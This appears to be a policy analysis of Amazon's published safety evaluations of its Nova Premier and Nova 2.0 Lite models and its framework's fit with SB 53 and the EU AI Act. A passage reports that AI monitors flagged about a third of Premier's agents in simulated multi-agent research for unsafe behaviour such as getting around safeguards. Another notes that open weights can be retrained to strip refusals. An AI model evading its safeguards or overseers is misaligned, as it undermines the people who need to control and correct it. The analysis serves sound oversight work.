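Amazon has published detailed framework evaluations of two models, Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite, and concluded that neither reached a Critical Capability Threshold. Outside reviewers agreed in the two areas where Amazon consulted them, weapons and automated AI research. Amazon published both evaluations about two months after releasing the models, without many of the numbers a reader would need to check the results. Searches turn up no revision of the framework since February 2025, although Amazon promised to revisit it at least once a year.

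### What Amazon tested

Krishna and colleagues, who work on responsible AI at Amazon, reported on Nova Premier in July 2025. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) covered a reasoning model from the next generation. In both studies, Amazon ran automated benchmarks and had people examine the model. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, assessed the weapons risk, and METR assessed automated AI research. Neither study names an outside reviewer for cyberattacks.

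The table gives the main benchmark scores, with Nova Pro, from December 2024, as the earlier model.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | Choosing the fix for a faulty laboratory procedure | 34% | 48% | 49% |
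| BioLP-bench | Finding and correcting such faults in writing | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting difficult virology work | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Cybench, unguided | Solving computer security puzzles | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Cybench, guided | The same puzzles, with structured hints | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

### Weapons

Between Nova Pro and Nova Premier, factual recall in biology and chemistry hardly changed, but the ability to troubleshoot laboratory work improved a lot. The virology result is the most striking because both newer models beat expert virologists, who average 22.1% on that test even with internet access. Krishna and colleagues reported the experts' score but did not discuss what it meant for the models to exceed it.

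The written test result is some evidence of expert-level knowledge, which is part of Amazon's threshold. The threshold also requires that the model enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. A written test can't show that, so someone has to observe non-experts working with the model.

Amazon did not report doing so for Nova Premier. Nemesys instead asked the model 120 biology questions, and three experts blind-scored each answer, which presumably means they saw neither one another's marks nor the model's identity. The model refused 17% of the questions, partly deflected 18% and answered the other 78 directly. Experts had tagged 44 of those 78 as questions the model should definitely not answer. Krishna and colleagues put the failure rate at 61%, which implies that about 72 of the 120 questions had that tag.

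The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats, and described its analysis as limited and exploratory. This finding is weaker than the headline, "safe for public release". The study also mentions uplift studies, but it describes no group working without the model, so it gives no baseline for measuring uplift.

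The evidence on Nova 2.0 Lite is better. Nemesys ran a study with nearly 800 participants and concluded that the model was below the overall threshold. But it found a "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological area, where help from the model improved the scientific and technical parts of participants' attack plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring on those topics, which was more than it had promised to do for a model below the threshold.

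Krishna and colleagues did not report how large the improvement was, how they distinguished "meaningful" uplift from the "material" uplift in the threshold, or whether anyone repeated the test with the new filters in place. They also left out the participants' backgrounds, the number in each group and the uncertainty of the results. Withholding the tasks is reasonable because they might help an attacker, but there are few good reasons to withhold the group sizes.

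The group sizes matter because they affect how small a difference the study could detect. If Nemesys had divided the 800 people equally among the four kinds of weapon, and then split each group equally between people with the model and people without it, each comparison would have had 100 people a side. A trial that size would usually detect a rise in success from 10% to 25%, but it would miss a rise from 10% to 15% about four times in five. "Below the threshold" could therefore mean that the model gave little help in the other three areas, or that the study could not have detected a moderate amount of help.

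### Cyberattacks

Cybench consists of 40 puzzles in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system or file and recover hidden text. Nova Premier showed more security knowledge than Nova Pro but solved no more of the puzzles. Nova 2.0 Lite did better, solving four puzzles unguided, up from one, and six with hints, up from three. Krishna and colleagues described this as a 7.5% improvement, but it was a gain of 7.5 percentage points. The numbers are so small that chance could explain much of the change, and most of the progress was on easy puzzles.

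Amazon's security teams also tried to use Premier to write malicious software that would evade detection and to find flaws in old versions of open-source programs. They concluded that its guardrails worked well enough, but Krishna and colleagues reported no success rates.

For Nova 2.0 Lite, testers used realistic networks built for security training. They let the model work alone, gave it more context where it failed, and finally had a person work alongside it. The only figure from these tests is a "marginal improvement (within 10% of human baseline)" in cloud security. This could mean that people did up to 10% better with the model or, much less reassuringly, that the model came within 10% of what people could do.

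The study is also inconsistent about the threshold. It first describes a model that would enable a "non-expert" to find and exploit serious flaws, whereas the framework refers to a moderately skilled person. A model that is useless to a novice might still be very useful to someone with a degree in the subject, so testing against the novice standard would be too lenient. The study's conclusion refers to moderately skilled people, so the inconsistency was probably loose drafting and not a change of policy.

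Both models scored low on the puzzles, so it is plausible that they were below the threshold. But the puzzles are at best a proxy for discovering new, high-value vulnerabilities, and Amazon published almost nothing about the tests closer to that task.

### Automated AI research

The case is strongest here because the models were so far from the threshold. Amazon used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning engineering tasks. One task is to repair a partly corrupted language model. Nova Premier worked out much of the damaged model's structure from error messages but submitted a repair that crashed. Nova 2.0 Lite copied in replacement parts of the wrong size and did not recover from the mistake. In another task, Nova 2.0 Lite designed a series of small models but overlooked the instruction to train one.

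METR rescored six of Premier's tasks by hand and found that every solution either did not work or fell well short of the reference solution. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold and that better prompting or modest further training would probably not change this. METR reached the same conclusion about Nova 2.0 Lite, but said it had relied primarily on results Amazon supplied. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out that the tests had severely underestimated the model.

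Krishna and colleagues call METR and Nemesys "independent auditors". For METR, "reviewer" would be more accurate, since it judged evidence that Amazon had mostly chosen and produced. METR also lists Amazon among the companies it has partnered with to pilot risk assessments. Its review still has some value, because METR had the transcripts and could have disagreed.

Another test of Premier had a less reassuring result. Amazon put several copies of the model into simulated research projects, some of them competitive, and used other AI models to flag unsafe behaviour such as getting around safeguards. Over 100 rounds, they flagged 32.2% of Premier's agents, compared with 17.4% of Nova Pro's. Amazon attributed the higher rate to Premier's ability to handle more complex interactions and said that nothing it observed crossed a threshold. However, the framework has no threshold for a model that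 evades its overseers, so such behaviour could hardly have crossed one. The study of Nova 2.0 Lite mentions multi-agent stress tests in its introduction but gives no results from them.

### Were these the tests the framework requires?

The Premier study blurs the framework's two separate evaluations of a model's maximal capability and its safeguards. In one security puzzle, a content filter stopped the model before it finished its attack, and Krishna and colleagues counted this as evidence of safety. The result shows that the filter worked, but not what the model could do for someone who got past the filter or who stole the weights and ran the model without one.

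METR noticed the same problem in the simulated research scenarios, where filters were also active. It recommended repeating some tests with the safeguards off, to check whether they had made the model look less capable than it was. The later study does not state whether Amazon did this for Nova 2.0 Lite.

Timing is also hard to check, because neither study dates its tests. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), submitted to the OECD, gives the Premier evaluation as an example of the company's pre-deployment testing. I see no particular reason to doubt this, but outsiders have only Amazon's word for it. On the public record, Amazon evaluated both models in all three areas, but at least some of Premier's tests fell short of a maximal capability evaluation. Whether Amazon ran fuller tests in private is unknown.

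### Did the results appear at launch?

Amazon promised to publish information about a model's evaluation "in connection with" its launch. It published Nova Premier's technical report on 30 April 2025, and the detailed framework study followed in July, more than two months later. Nova 2.0 Lite became available in early December 2025, and its study is dated 27 January 2026, about eight weeks later.

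Krishna and colleagues describe their July study as the first disclosure of its kind about Premier's performance against the thresholds. Customers could use the model for two months before they could read about the 44 questions it should have refused. I would call this late, but not clearly a broken promise, because the framework sets no deadline or minimum amount of information to disclose.

These two studies are the only detailed framework evaluations of Nova models that searches turn up. Amazon introduced Nova 2 as a family of four models, and in January 2026 it promised to publish safety reports on later Nova models "as they are made generally available". That wording is narrower than the framework's because it doesn't require a report on a model still in preview, which a company can offer to selected customers for months before making it generally available.

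Constantin (2026) reported on 30 July, in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, that Amazon was retiring several Nova models, including Premier and Omni, to concentrate on a single frontier model.

### Ergo and open weights

Amazon (2026) introduced a model called Ergo on 1 December 2026 and released its weights for anyone to download. Amazon calls Ergo a "frontier open-weights model", so the framework should apply. If a detailed study of Ergo takes as long as the Nova studies did, it will appear around the end of January 2027.

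A delay matters more for Ergo than it did for Nova. After Nemesys found radiological uplift in Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon could add filters because the model ran on its own servers. But Amazon gives away Ergo's weights, so it can't add filters to copies on other people's computers or recall those copies if a later test goes badly. Users can also retrain Ergo to remove its refusals. Much of the framework consists of security measures to protect weights from theft, which don't help when the weights are public.

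An adequate evaluation of Ergo would therefore test the model without outside filters, and after a determined attempt to retrain it for harmful purposes. Amazon promises in its framework that it trains its models to resist malicious fine-tuning, but for an open model it needs to publish a result that supports this.

Ergo also shows how the moving baseline in the weapons and cyber thresholds can exempt a model from safeguards. In Amazon's own comparison, Ergo scores 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a rival open-weights model, scores 77.9%. On a set of scientific computing tasks, Ergo scores 21.3% and Kimi 35.7%. Neither benchmark measures help with weapons or cyberattacks. But if the two models are also similar in those areas, Amazon could find that Ergo adds nothing material to what the public already has, however dangerous both models are, and the framework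 would then permit its release without requiring any safeguards.

### Has Amazon revised the framework?

Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least annually, so the first review was due by February 2026. The Nova 2.0 Lite study, published two weeks before that deadline, cites the original file, and searches found no later version. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five other companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

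This does not prove that Amazon broke its promise. Amazon promised only to "revisit" the text, and senior staff could have reread it in February 2026 and decided that it needed no changes, without announcing this. When asked in its report to the OECD when it updates its policies, Amazon described a central governance team that drives "consistent policy review" but gave no date.

Amazon also promised to update the framework as needed when the technology changes significantly, and its inaction on that promise is harder to excuse. Since February 2025, Amazon's own testers have found uplift that was worth acting on even though it fell below the framework's threshold, and the company has gone from hosting its models to releasing one with open weights. The framework provides for neither. An intermediate threshold would address the lower level of uplift, and a separate rule would address open weights.

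### What the law now requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, described its approach as transparency that generates evidence. For companies it covers, the law would replace several of Amazon's loosest promises with firmer duties:

- A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of third parties, as the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out.
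- A large developer must update its framework annually. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons, according to DLA Piper (2025), another law firm.
- It must also report catastrophic risk assessments to the state, as ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) notes. Amazon's framework has no such duty.

Under these rules, a large developer could not wait two months to summarise its results. But Amazon released both Nova models before the law took effect, so their timing could not have broken it.

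SB 53 may not cover Amazon. The law defines a large developer as one that has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Amazon far exceeds the revenue threshold, but searches turn up no statement from the company on whether any of its models passes the computing threshold. They also turn up no separate framework written to comply with the law.

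It isn't obvious from a rough calculation whether Ergo's training reached 10²⁶ operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Amazon lists Ergo at 598 billion parameters. If all of them worked on every token, training would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 28 trillion tokens, a realistic amount for a large model. But Ergo has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. If it used a tenth of them (an invented figure), it would need 280 trillion tokens, which is probably too many. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which also counts toward the total and can take a lot of computation.

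The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Ergo would reach that threshold at 28 trillion tokens even with only a tenth of its parameters active. Amazon has signed the EU's Code of Practice for such models, which is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act's binding duties. The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce those duties in August 2026.

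For models with systemic risk, signatories to the Code must maintain a safety framework, assess it at least once a year, and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, normally before release. They must consider loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Amazon's 2025 framework omits loss of control and harmful manipulation, so on its own it would not satisfy the Code.

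Amazon may have written a fuller framework for the EU's AI Office than the one it has made public. The Code requires companies to send their frameworks to the Office but to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. Searches turn up no such summary from Amazon.

Amazon's OECD report, dated 31 October 2025, does not supply the missing information and mostly refers readers back to the framework and the Premier study. Amazon wrote that it gives enterprise customers more detailed information about risk management directly. In response to a question about whether it reports incidents publicly, Amazon described its channels for sharing information but named no incident.

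Apart from the reviews Amazon arranged with METR and Nemesys, searches turn up no outside body that has tested whether Amazon does what its framework requires. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* independently scores how much the company discloses about its models, not whether it follows its safety framework. For example, it gave Amazon a point for naming the broad ways it acquires training data.
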